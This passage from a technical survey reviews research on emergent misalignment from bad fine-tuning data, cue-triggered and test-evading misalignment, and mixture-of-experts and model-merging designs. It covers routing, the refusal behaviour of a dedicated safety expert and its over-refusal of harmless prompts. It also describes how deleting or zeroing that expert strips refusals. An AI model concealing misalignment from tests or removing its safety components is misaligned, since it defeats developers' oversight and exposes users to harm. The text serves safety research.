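The accounts differ on what should happen when the bad data covers more subjects. On the inference account, a fixed amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers more subjects. Suppose two kinds of author could have written some bad code, one who is reckless about everything and one who is bad only at code, and the second kind is ten times as common. More bad code does not help to tell them apart. Now add one bad answer each on medicine, finance and sport. If the reckless author gives bad answers 90 per cent of the time and the other author 5 per cent of the time, each bad answer multiplies the odds by 18. Together, the three answers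 move the odds from 10 to 1 against the reckless author to about 580 to 1 in favour.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad data, and found features that fit the idea of an author. The feature that mattered most, which they named the "toxic persona", was active on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Combining both accounts, they propose that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplifies one because this is an easy way to predict the bad answers.

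Nadaf looked for this structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on harmful data. He gave the model the same text twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful, so the difference in its activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. He did this for code, medicine, finance and sport, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The four sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would, and most of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style.

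He then removed these shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0, while removing random directions left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the structure exists beforehand and that misalignment needs it to form, but weaker evidence about what the structure is. Removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. When he fine-tuned this model on the original code datasets, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) than the insecure version (1.8 to 5.2 per cent), the reverse of the result that inspired the inference account.

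The accounts may differ less than they seem to. If a model already has a compact way to represent a reckless author, optimisation will probably find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer a model towards a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but kept the model better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. This result fits either account, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the explanation as contested.

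### One run on four domains, or four runs merged

Nadaf's last experiment comes closest to a study of data splitting. He fixed the total amount of bad data at about 230,000 tokens and spread it over code, medicine, finance and sport. He trained one model on all four domains together. He also trained a separate model on each domain, using the same amount of that domain's data as in the mixture, and added the four resulting task vectors. Finally, he trained a model on *good* data from four domains to show the effect of variety alone.

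He measured the change in

$$M^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i^+ \mid q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is a question unrelated to the training data, $a_i^+$ is a misaligned answer written in advance and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it. The units are nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

| Training | Rise in $M^+$ |
|---|---|
| One run on bad data from four domains | 128.2 |
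| Four runs on one domain each, merged | 115.6 |
| One run on good data from four domains | 115.2 |

The single run gained about 13 nats more than either alternative. Bad examples from different domains apparently reinforced each other during training in a way that adding the finished weights didn't reproduce. The inference account predicts this. But the effect was about a tenth of the total rise, much smaller than in the invented example and well below the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for a large effect.

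The result also depends on the measure, because fine-tuning made aligned answers to the same questions more likely too. When Nadaf subtracted that rise, the single run was 9.2 nats below the merged model, though still 6.3 nats above the run on good data. With only two domains, finance and sport reinforced each other, but neither pair that included code did.

The models' actual answers do not settle whether spreading bad data over more subjects increases the harm. The four-domain run gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for the run on good data, so the bad content clearly mattered. But single-domain runs averaged 15.4 per cent, which could differ from the four-domain figure by chance, and a run on code and finance alone reached 41.0 per cent. Nadaf concludes that the spread does increase the harm. The results are mixed and come from a single 14-billion-parameter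 model, so they support little more than not counting on variety as a protection.

His "spreading" also means more subjects within one run. Spreading data across more runs is a different change, and in this experiment the version with separate runs did slightly less harm on the main measure. Merging may account for part of that difference, because adding several task vectors often weakens the effect of each one.

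### Mixing in clean data

Most real datasets contain far more good examples than bad ones. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75 per cent of the code was bad. At 5 per cent, the models still scored zero for misalignment, although the bad data had already made the toxic persona feature noticeably more active.

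Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixed unrelated chat data into bad medical, financial and sports advice. This reduced misalignment only slightly, and the subject of the bad advice mattered far more than whether chat data was added.

Dilution can also hide misalignment from standard tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with harmless chat. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the researchers added an instruction to the same questions to format the answer like code, GPT-4o trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2 per cent of the time. The models had learned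 to behave badly in settings that resembled the bad examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course control data also gave misaligned answers when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, did see misalignment on ordinary questions at 75 per cent insecure code, possibly because they used different clean data. Dubiński and colleagues used chat, which looks nothing like code, so the model could learn to switch behaviour based on format. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers to similar coding requests, so the model could not use format in this way. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two teams also used different questions and graders.

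Training on clean data afterwards, instead of mixing it in, has a similar limit. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, however, used up to 10,000 harmless conversations and could still bring the misalignment back with prompts that resembled code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that a few good examples repaired a model almost at once, but that the length of the responses explained most of the repair. When the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned again.

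### When clean data strengthens the effect

In all of these mixtures, the bad data was harmful by itself. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found data that had almost no effect until they added clean examples.

One of their demonstrations used a harmless trait, answering in German. A model instructed to speak German wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on them. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the same small cue. Trained on these lists alone, the second model never answered in German. When the researchers added a much larger set of ordinary lists requested without the cue, it answered in German on 72 per cent of test prompts with the cue and on none without it. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect, so the extra training steps cannot explain it.

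This is probably because the task and the cue always appear together in the original lists, so training ties the trait mostly to the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the trait doesn't show. In the clean lists, the task appears without the trait, so only the cue predicts the trait.

The effect was smaller with examples of cheating on tests. When the researchers added clean answers to similar tasks, the rate of misaligned answers with the cue rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, while the rate without it hardly changed. The untrained model's rate was 4.3 per cent. Less closely related clean data had a weaker effect, and mathematics problems had none.

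Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and constructed the bad data themselves. Their result does not hold in every case. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also tied bad examples to a cue, but found that the amount of clean data made little difference. Misalignment with the cue was 22.8 per cent with no clean data and 18.5 per cent with the most. Still, Clarke and colleagues' result shows that a shard can look harmless when tested alone and become harmful as part of a larger set.

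This is relevant to distilling several specialists into one student, as in *Solar Open 2*. Clarke and colleagues suggest that if one specialist has an unwanted trait, its domain could act as the cue while the other specialists supply the clean contrast. The student would then show the trait only in that domain. They have not tested this.

### Good examples that do harm elsewhere

Filtering out every bad example before dividing the data may not prevent misalignment, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 1,000 examples in which it is normal to choose by sex, such as selecting animals for breeding, then asked the models about fairness between people, for example at work. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1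 per cent. Training on advice to keep and share research data had a similar effect on answers about users' private data, where the rate rose from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent.

The damage stayed within the matching subject, and the models still did well on the usual questions for emergent misalignment. They don't seem to have learned to imitate a reckless author. The breeding questions and the fairness questions have similar structures, so the models represent them similarly, and training on one changes their answers to the other. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar structure.

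These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Bakman and colleagues wrote each test question as a close counterpart to a training example. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above their starting level. The effect also appeared, more weakly, with real data. The researchers picked 391 examples from the Dolly dataset that asked the model to choose between options such as vehicles. Training on these made answers about groups of people less fair than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

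In the privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment, but adding 50 good answers about users' private data brought it back to its original level. A broad dataset might contain a few such answers by chance, but a split by topic could easily send them to a different run from the harmful data.

### Where to put suspect data

None of these studies gave several runs the same bad data in different arrangements, so the advice that follows is inference. Suppose a developer has 60,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 6,000 give bad medical advice, and divides them equally among ten runs:

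| Arrangement | Runs with bad data | Bad examples in each | Share of the shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10 | about 600 | about 10% |
| All in one shard | 1 | 6,000 | 100% |

The random split leaves the share of bad examples in each model's data at about 10 per cent. Going by Wang and colleagues' results, that might be too little to show up on standard tests but enough to change the models internally. Comparing the ten models wouldn't reveal this change, because all of them would have changed in much the same way.

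If all the bad data were in one shard, one model would probably become visibly misaligned and the other nine would not. That makes the problem easier to find, and the developer could then discard the bad run. When training data was narrow, Minder and colleagues could often identify what a model had trained on from its activations, but mixing in even a little unrelated text made this harder. Giving data that is already under suspicion its own run therefore seems better, provided that someone tests the model before using it. Without that test, a router would send medical questions to the misaligned expert, and averaging the models would carry some of the bad run's weights into the final one.

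If the suspect data covers several subjects, Nadaf's results slightly favour a separate run for each subject. The number of suspect examples in a shard is a poor guide to its risk, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others.

Tests should also match what each shard contained. A model whose shard included code should answer general questions in a code-like format as well as in plain conversation, and models trained on other shards should be tested with the subjects or templates of those shards. Clarke and colleagues also propose removing labels and templates that identify a source before combining data, so that the model cannot use them as cues, though they have not tried this. A shard that passed its own test needs another after the developer pools it with the rest, because the clean data around it can change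 what the model learns.

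## Experts trained on separate domains

A developer who trains a separate expert on each kind of data can keep the experts separate inside one system instead of pooling the data again or averaging the finished weights. The input then determines how much each expert contributes. What the system refuses or favours therefore depends on both what each expert learned and how much it contributes for a given input.

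### Whole models side by side

In Branch-Train-Merge, from 2022, every expert remains a complete model. Li and colleagues spent about half of their computing budget on a shared seed model and the rest on copies for eight domains. The system combines the experts' next-word predictions as follows:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w_j = \frac{\rho_j\, p_j(x_{<t})}{\sum_i \rho_i\, p_i(x_{<t})}.$$

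Here $p_j(x_{<t})$ is the probability that expert $j$ gives to the text so far, and $\rho_j$ is a starting weight estimated from sample text.

When experts start with equal weights, the one that best predicts a prompt gets the most weight, even if another would handle the prompt more carefully. Suppose a code expert assigns a request for malicious software four times the probability that a safety-trained expert does. The code expert then gets a weight of 0.8 and the safety expert 0.2. If the code expert begins a refusal with probability 0.1 and the safety expert with probability 0.9, the combination begins one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

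Li and colleagues also tested whether the experts need different kinds of text. They pooled the eight domains, divided the pool at random into eight shards and repeated the procedure. The table gives perplexity on 16 domains, where lower is better, for systems trained with the same amount of computation:

| System | 125 million parameters per model | 1.3 billion parameters per model |
|---|---|---|
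| One model trained on everything | 22.5 | 16.3 |
| Eight experts, random shards | 24.7 | 18.9 |
| Eight experts, one domain each | 19.8 | 14.6 |

Splitting the data at random was worse than not splitting it. After the seed phase, each expert trained on only about an eighth as much text as the single model did. A domain expert makes up for this by training only on the kind of text it will later handle. Experts trained on random shards lack this advantage, and Li and colleagues suspect that these experts make much the same mistakes, so combining them corrects little.

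This experiment measured only loss, but it fits the evidence from Olmo's preference data that models trained on large random shards learn nearly the same values. Which expert answers can matter a great deal with domain experts, but it hardly matters with experts from random shards if they are almost interchangeable.

Keeping the experts separate also makes it possible to remove one. When Li and colleagues removed the expert for a domain, perplexity on that domain rose by 9.4 if the seed model had trained on the same domains, and by about 12 to 14 if it had trained on a different corpus. Removing an expert deletes what its run learned after branching, but what the seed model learned earlier remains in every other expert. Li and colleagues also warn that labels based on a document's source are too coarse to isolate hateful text, so removing one expert would not reliably remove what the others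 learned from it.

### Expert blocks and a trained router

Running many complete models is expensive, and it leaves no single model for a developer to put through post-training. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, combined the experts inside one network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feedforward block, which processes each word's representation separately. Branch-Train-MiX keeps the experts' feedforward blocks side by side and averages their other weights. In every layer, a router then scores the blocks for each token and usually runs the best two:

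$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\, F_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the token's representation, $F_i$ is the block from expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is the router's weight for it. Networks of this kind are called mixture-of-experts models.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and kept the original model as a fourth expert. They then trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources so that the router could learn.

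Without a penalty for uneven use, the router used the maths expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. With the penalty, it used the code expert most for both code and maths. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested only capabilities, but if the experts had different refusal habits, a setting meant to balance the workload could change which habits users saw.

### FlexOlmo and the right to withdraw data

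Branch-Train-MiX needs everyone's data in one place for its last stage, but FlexOlmo has no such stage. In the design by Shi and colleagues, each data owner adds a trainable copy of the public model's feedforward blocks and freezes everything else, including the attention weights. Because every owner trains new blocks with the same frozen weights, the blocks work together later even though no run included another owner's block.

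Each owner also trains one row of the router. This row, $r_i$, starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so it roughly describes their content. Expert $i$ beats the public expert for a token $x$ when

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x,$$

where $b_i$ is a negative number that makes the new expert take part only if it is a clearly better match. To withdraw, an owner deletes the block and the row, the only weights that trained on its data.

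Shi and colleagues tested the method with seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model averaged 52.4 on a wide range of capability tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but changed little else. Sharing an expert can still leak a little data. The researchers recovered 0.7 per cent of sampled maths documents from a model that included the maths expert, compared with 0.1 per cent from a model never trained on them.

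They did not measure values, but they suggest that a research group could switch on an expert trained on toxic text to help detect such text, while a public application could leave it off. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) similarly confine dangerous knowledge to modules that a developer can switch on or off.

### BAR: safety as one expert among several

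These three methods were designed for pretraining. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, with a method called Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR). They started from a 7-billion-parameter chat model derived from Olmo 2 and trained four experts, one each for maths, code, tool use and safety.

Each run has two sets of feedforward blocks. One is the "anchor", a frozen copy of the chat model's blocks. The other is trainable and starts from the model's weights *before* post-training, so it has no assistant habits of its own at first. The weights that the two sets share, such as attention, thaw gradually:

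| Stage | Experts that go through it | What trains | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Maths, code | The expert's own blocks | The anchor and all shared weights |
| SFT | All four | Also the layers that read tokens in and turn the output into words | The anchor and the other shared weights, including attention |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths, code | Also all remaining shared weights | The anchor |
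| Router training, after merging | The combined model | The router | Everything else |

FlexOlmo's stricter freezing did not work here. With all the shared weights frozen, reinforcement learning on maths made no progress. The tool-use expert's input and output layers have to learn new symbols for tool calls, and it scored 46.4 on its own benchmark when it could adjust those layers and 20.3 when it could not.

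After the four runs, Morrison and colleagues combined the anchor and the four experts into one model and averaged the shared weights that had diverged. They then trained the router on 5 per cent of the SFT data, sampled from every domain.

In a blog post about the method, Morrison and colleagues list safety constraints among the behaviours that require changes to shared weights. Their safety expert was trained only with SFT, which left its attention weights unchanged, yet it had the highest safety score of the four experts. This result suggests that the changes to shared weights can be small.

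#### The safety scores

The safety score averages five benchmarks. Four mainly test whether a model resists harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals). The fifth uses only harmless prompts and gives credit for answering them. The starting model scored 51.3.

| Expert | SFT on its own domain only | SFT with general data added | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
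| Maths | 43.2 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Code | 65.4 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Tool use | 73.2 | 79.1 | (none) |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.6 | (none) |

The combined model scored 74.9 with the anchor and the maths, code and tool-use experts. Adding the safety expert raised this to 94.0. Morrison and colleagues also retrained a single model on all the new data, which scored 92.8 without new midtraining and 90.4 with it.

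The finished maths expert scored 24 points higher on safety than the starting model, but this gain came from general SFT data rather than maths. All the experts in the combined model trained on the general data as well as their own domain, because without it they became much worse at conversation and other general tasks. The maths expert trained on maths alone was less safe than the starting model, scoring almost 30 points below the version that also trained on general data.

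Every mixture $p_k$ included a shared source that affected refusals, so the runs were not cleanly split by domain, and the 74.9 reflects that source as well as the three domains. Without shared data, the combined experts would probably have been less cautious, leaving more for the safety expert to correct.

The large benefit from the general data is puzzling because the starting model had already trained on it and scored only 51.3. After that training, the model went through reinforcement learning for following precise instructions, which may have weakened its refusals. Alternatively, the experts may have learned more from the data because their blocks started from weights without any post-training. Each explanation would need a separate test.

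#### What the scores leave out

The tool-use expert trained only on its own domain shows that a refusal benchmark can be misleading. It scored 89.1 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 66.6 for the version trained with general data. But it scored only 62.8 on the harmless prompts, where the other version scored 99.2, and it scored 17 points lower on a general knowledge test. Much of its apparent caution was probably a general inability to give useful answers.

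The safety expert had a milder cost of the same kind. Adding it to the combined model lowered the score on harmless prompts from 98.8 to 88.0, so the model failed to answer about one in eight of them. (A second set of results for the five-expert model gives 90.8.)

The single model retrained without new midtraining scored 98.8 on harmless prompts and averaged about 91 on the other four benchmarks, where BAR averaged about 95. BAR's overall score was 1.2 points higher because its greater resistance to harmful requests outweighed its more frequent refusals of harmless ones. A developer who cares about both kinds of error might reasonably prefer the retrained model.

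None of these benchmarks tests honesty, political leaning or behaviour as an agent. If the experts differed on these traits, the combined model's values could vary with the topic, because a question about tax and a request for code would draw on different experts. A general values questionnaire would then mostly measure the experts that the router uses for questionnaires.

### When caution depends on the router

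BAR's combined model was far more cautious with the safety expert than without it, so its caution depends on how much weight the router gives that expert when a harmful request arrives. Unlike maths problems, harmful requests don't share a subject. They can involve chemistry, code or someone's bank account, so another expert may match them better. The router therefore has to detect whether a request is harmful as well as what it is about.

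In its standard form, BAR runs all five experts on every token, and the router only sets their weights. Morrison and colleagues also retrained the router to run fewer experts:

| Experts running per token | Safety score | Harmless prompts | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 55.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 90.8 | 56.2 |

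The system stayed cautious with a single expert, but its maths score fell below the starting model's 23.6. The router may have learned to recognise harmful prompts well, or it may have sent many prompts of every kind to the safety expert. Sending so many prompts there would help explain both the poor maths and the lower score on harmless prompts, and it would make the system harder to fool but more likely to refuse needlessly. A record of which experts handled which prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

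Later fine-tuning could break the arrangement even if it did not change the safety expert. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on either harmful or ordinary data shifts the routing of harmful requests away from the experts that matter most for safety. It proposes penalising changes to this routing during fine-tuning. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) alternates between training the safety-critical experts to refuse and keeping the routing of jailbreak prompts close to a reference.

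The same problem could arise whenever a developer adds an expert to BAR, which requires retraining the router. If the new sample contains few harmful requests, or none that resemble the new expert's domain, retraining will do little to teach the router to send such requests to the safety expert. A penalty for uneven use of experts, like the one in Branch-Train-MiX, could also move tokens towards or away from the safety expert. Morrison and colleagues tested neither case, but they found that safety scores stayed between 92.9 and 94.3 when they swapped in different versions of the maths and code experts, so routine upgrades need not reduce safety.

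The router can also make a system safer than its parts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which each expert trains on unsafe answers from a different domain. The developer then freezes the experts and trains only a router, on a smaller set of safe answers, to combine the experts so that the response is safe. Testing each expert separately would give a poor idea of how such a system behaves.

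Many mixture-of-experts models have no designated safety expert, because all their experts train together. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that some of these models route harmful and harmless prompts to noticeably different experts. Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer, showed little sign of this. In Ai2's *EMO* (2026), groups of experts form from the data during pretraining rather than following human-chosen domains. A developer would have to run tests to find which groups, if any, the model's refusals depend on.

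BAR's separate safety expert is easy for developers to locate, but also for attackers. Anyone who has the weights could delete the expert or set its router weight to zero. As a rough indication of the effect, the model scored 62.8 on HarmBench without that expert and 90.0 with it. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from an ordinary model, but deleting an expert requires no training. Data owners in FlexOlmo want to be able to withdraw a module cleanly, but this ability is a weakness when the module is responsible for safety.

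### Protecting safety from later training

In a single model, safety usually depends on SFT examples, because a program cannot easily check whether a refusal was appropriate. Reinforcement learning on maths and code often comes afterwards and does not reward appropriate refusals. Morrison and colleagues argue that this later training erodes safety, and that BAR avoids the problem by training each domain in a separate run.

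In BAR, reinforcement learning on maths never changes the safety expert's feedforward blocks. It does change the attention weights, which all the experts later share. Since only the maths and code runs adjust attention, averaging over the four runs gives

$$\theta_{\text{attention}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\Delta_{\text{maths}} + \Delta_{\text{code}}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change that one run made. The safety expert therefore ends up with attention weights it never trained with, although the changes are probably small. The learning rate during reinforcement learning was less than a hundredth of the rate during SFT.

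The expert swaps are the best evidence that this protection works. The combined model scored 92.9 for safety when its maths expert had only midtraining and SFT. When the maths expert had also gone through reinforcement learning, the combined model scored 94.0 for safety and 13 points higher in maths.

The evidence that a single model would have lost much safety is weaker. The retrained models scored 1.2 and 3.6 points below BAR, which is within the variation that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. Another comparison model trained on the new domains one after another, without midtraining, and scored 93.1. Serious forgetting should have lowered that score, unless the model trained on safety last. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require measuring the same model's safety just before and just after that stage.

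Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, made this kind of before-and-after comparison. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct and a penalty of strength $\beta$ discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Suppose that for a given prompt, a way of answering $r$ is correct with probability $g(r)$ and safe with probability $s(r)$. At the optimum, training multiplies the original probability of $r$ by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a safe answer then changes by

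$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with both quantities calculated under the starting model. If correct answers are no more or less likely to be safe than incorrect ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This result applies to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on maths could still affect its answers to harmful requests that never appear in training. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Across five sets of harmful prompts and six models trained on maths or code, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points, but it rose by about 25 points in two models that learned maths reasoning through SFT.

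The average for reinforcement learning includes three runs that started from models without chat training, which had less safety to lose. After this training, the safest starting model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, got somewhat worse on the largest set of prompts, with harmful answers rising from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, but showed no clear change on the four smaller sets. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also lists greater susceptibility to jailbreaks as a risk of this training. But the two models trained from the same Qwen model through SFT gave 27.5 and 50.3 per cent harmful answers on the largest set.

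SFT on other domains therefore looks like a greater threat to safety than late reinforcement learning. BAR's results support this: SFT on maths alone lowered the safety score by 8 points, while reinforcement learning changed the maths and code experts' scores by less than 3 points. Separate runs protect the safety expert's blocks from both kinds of training.

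## Averaging separately trained models

BAR can protect its safety expert because each expert remains a distinct part of a larger network. Averaging the runs' weights instead produces a single model of ordinary size, with no router to train and no extra computation per answer, but no part of that model belongs to one run. Averaging shrinks each run's changes and combines them in the same weights, where they overlap and sometimes cancel. The merged model's behaviour depends on how much of each change remains.

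### The main merging rules

Suppose $K$ runs start from the same weights $\theta_0$ and end at $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. The linear merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,(\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

Each bracket is one run's task vector. If the $\alpha_k$ sum to one, this is a weighted average of the finished models. With five runs and equal weights, each task vector shrinks to a fifth of its size. A variant called task arithmetic makes up for this by letting the $\alpha_k$ sum to more than one.

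TIES is meant to keep changes from different runs from cancelling each other. It first drops the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose five runs change one weight by +0.50, +0.30, −0.60, +0.01 and −0.01. A plain average gives +0.04. TIES drops the two tiny changes, gets a total of +0.20 from the rest, and averages +0.50 and +0.30 to get +0.40. If only one of the five runs had changed that weight, by +0.50, TIES would keep the full +0.50, while a plain average would give +0.10.

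DARE sets a random share $p$ of the entries in each task vector to zero and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$, so the expected change stays the same but changes from different runs overlap less. Developers often apply TIES afterwards, a combination known as DARE-TIES.

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, merges two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{SLERP}} = c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2, \qquad c_1 = \frac{\sin(\Omega - t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{\sin t\Omega}{\sin\Omega},$$

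where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors, each coefficient is about 0.71 instead of 0.5. But models fine-tuned from the same start usually lie at a very small angle to each other, and SLERP then gives almost the same result as a plain average.

### When merging matches training on the mixed data

An example with a single weight shows when merging separate runs gives the same result as one run on all the data. Take two datasets with the losses

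$$L_1(\theta) = \tfrac{4}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_2(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + 1)^2.$$

A run on the first dataset ends with the weight at +1, and a run on the second ends with it at −1. The first loss has a curvature of 4 and the second has a curvature of 1, so the first rises more steeply as the weight moves away from its best value. Averaging the weights from the two finished runs gives 0. A single run on equal amounts of both datasets ends where the two slopes cancel, at $4(\theta - 1) + (\theta + 1) = 0$, which gives $\theta = 0.6$.

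The single run ends closer to +1 because errors on the first dataset raise the loss more. Averaging doesn't account for that difference. For example, a positive weight might make the model refuse and a negative one make it comply. If the safety data had the higher curvature, joint training would leave the model inclined to refuse, while averaging would leave it neutral.

In this example, a developer could get back to 0.6 by giving the first run a merging weight of 0.8, in proportion to its curvature. But a real model has billions of parameters with different curvatures, while the merging weight $\alpha_k$ is usually a single number for the whole run.

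The length of training also matters. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, the two methods give:

| Steps in each run | Average of the two runs | One run on both datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.458 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.598 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.6 |

After one step the results are identical. The first run then levels off near +1 while the slower second run keeps moving towards −1, which brings the average back to 0.

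Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MergeMix*, derive the general version. Suppose that a mixed run draws on source $k$ with proportion $\lambda_k$, that the merge uses the same numbers as its weights, and that every run takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$. Then

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_{\text{merge}} \approx \frac{(\eta T)^2}{2}\left(\sum_{k,j} \lambda_k \lambda_j H_k g_j - \sum_k \lambda_k H_k g_k\right),$$

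where $g_k$ is the gradient of source $k$ at the start and $H_k$ is its curvature. The terms that grow in proportion to $T$ are the same in both cases and cancel. The remaining difference depends on how training on one source changes the gradient of another, which is also why the order of the data matters. It grows with the square of the training length.

### Using merges to predict mixtures

Developers can use this approximation to compare candidate data mixtures with less compute than training a model on each one would take. They can do one short training run per data source, merge the resulting models in many different proportions and test the merged models.

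Wang and colleagues used merged models to choose the data proportions for the midtraining of a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters. They trained four separate models, on mathematics, code, instruction data and web text, for about 5 billion tokens each. They tested 40 merges of these models, fitted a model that predicts scores from the merging weights, and used the weights with the highest predicted score as the data proportions for a full 200-billion-token run. That run averaged 58.4 on capability benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a mixture the company's data team had tuned by hand. The search used 20 billion tokens of training, about a hundredth of what ten full-length trials would have needed.

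To check the predictions, they trained models on 12 other mixtures and compared their ranking with the one predicted from the merges. The rank correlation was 0.92 overall and ranged from 0.72 for language tasks to 0.98 for knowledge. The merges did not predict exact scores. In a simpler test with only mathematics and code, the merged models' scores differed by a fairly constant amount from those of models trained on the mixtures themselves.

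Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, took a similar approach to choosing which data to include. They divided scientific papers by field and year, and Wikipedia articles by topic, then trained a separate 130-million-parameter model on each part. All the models started from one already trained on 42 billion tokens of general text. To predict the effect of training on two or three parts together, they averaged the weights of the matching models. On text from unrelated sources, the averaged models' perplexity correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with that of models trained on the combined parts. Averaging the separate models' scores instead of their weights gave weaker correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

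The parts of the training data should be similar in size. When fields differed in size, Na and colleagues got the best predictions by splitting them into equal units, training one model on each unit and averaging the models. Averages of small models also predicted how 1.1-billion-parameter models would rank, with a correlation of 0.93.

Neither team tested refusals or any other value. Na and colleagues measured only perplexity and list this among their limitations. If the method worked for values, a developer could predict how a new shard would affect refusals before training on the full mixture. But a small change in the weights can change the refusal rate abruptly, so an approximation that works for perplexity may not work for refusals.

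### Mixing or merging safety data

Several groups have asked whether it is better to mix safety data with other data in one run or to train a separate safety model and merge it in. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, an early comparison, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters and no special safety training. They trained one copy on safety data, one on general instructions and one on a mix with 15 per cent safety data. They then merged the first two copies and compared the result with the third.

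The table shows how much each method changed the number of harmful answers relative to the original model, and how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's on general tasks. Both figures are averages over six languages.

| Method | Harm after SFT | General win rate after SFT | Harm after DPO | General win rate after DPO |
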